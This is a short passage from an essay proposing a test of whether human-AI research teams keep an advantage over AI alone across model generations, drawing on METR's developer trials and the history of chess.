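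Nobody has yet made this comparison on a large scale for research. METR's trials compared developers with and without AI, but did not include AI working alone. A full test would give the same unsolved problems to scientists alone, to AI alone and to both together, and repeat this with each new generation of models. If the combined group's advantage over AI alone kept shrinking, as it did in chess, augmented scientists would be a stage on the way to automated researchers. If the advantage held steady or grew, people with tools could keep matching AI's contributions to science, because the best research would still need both.
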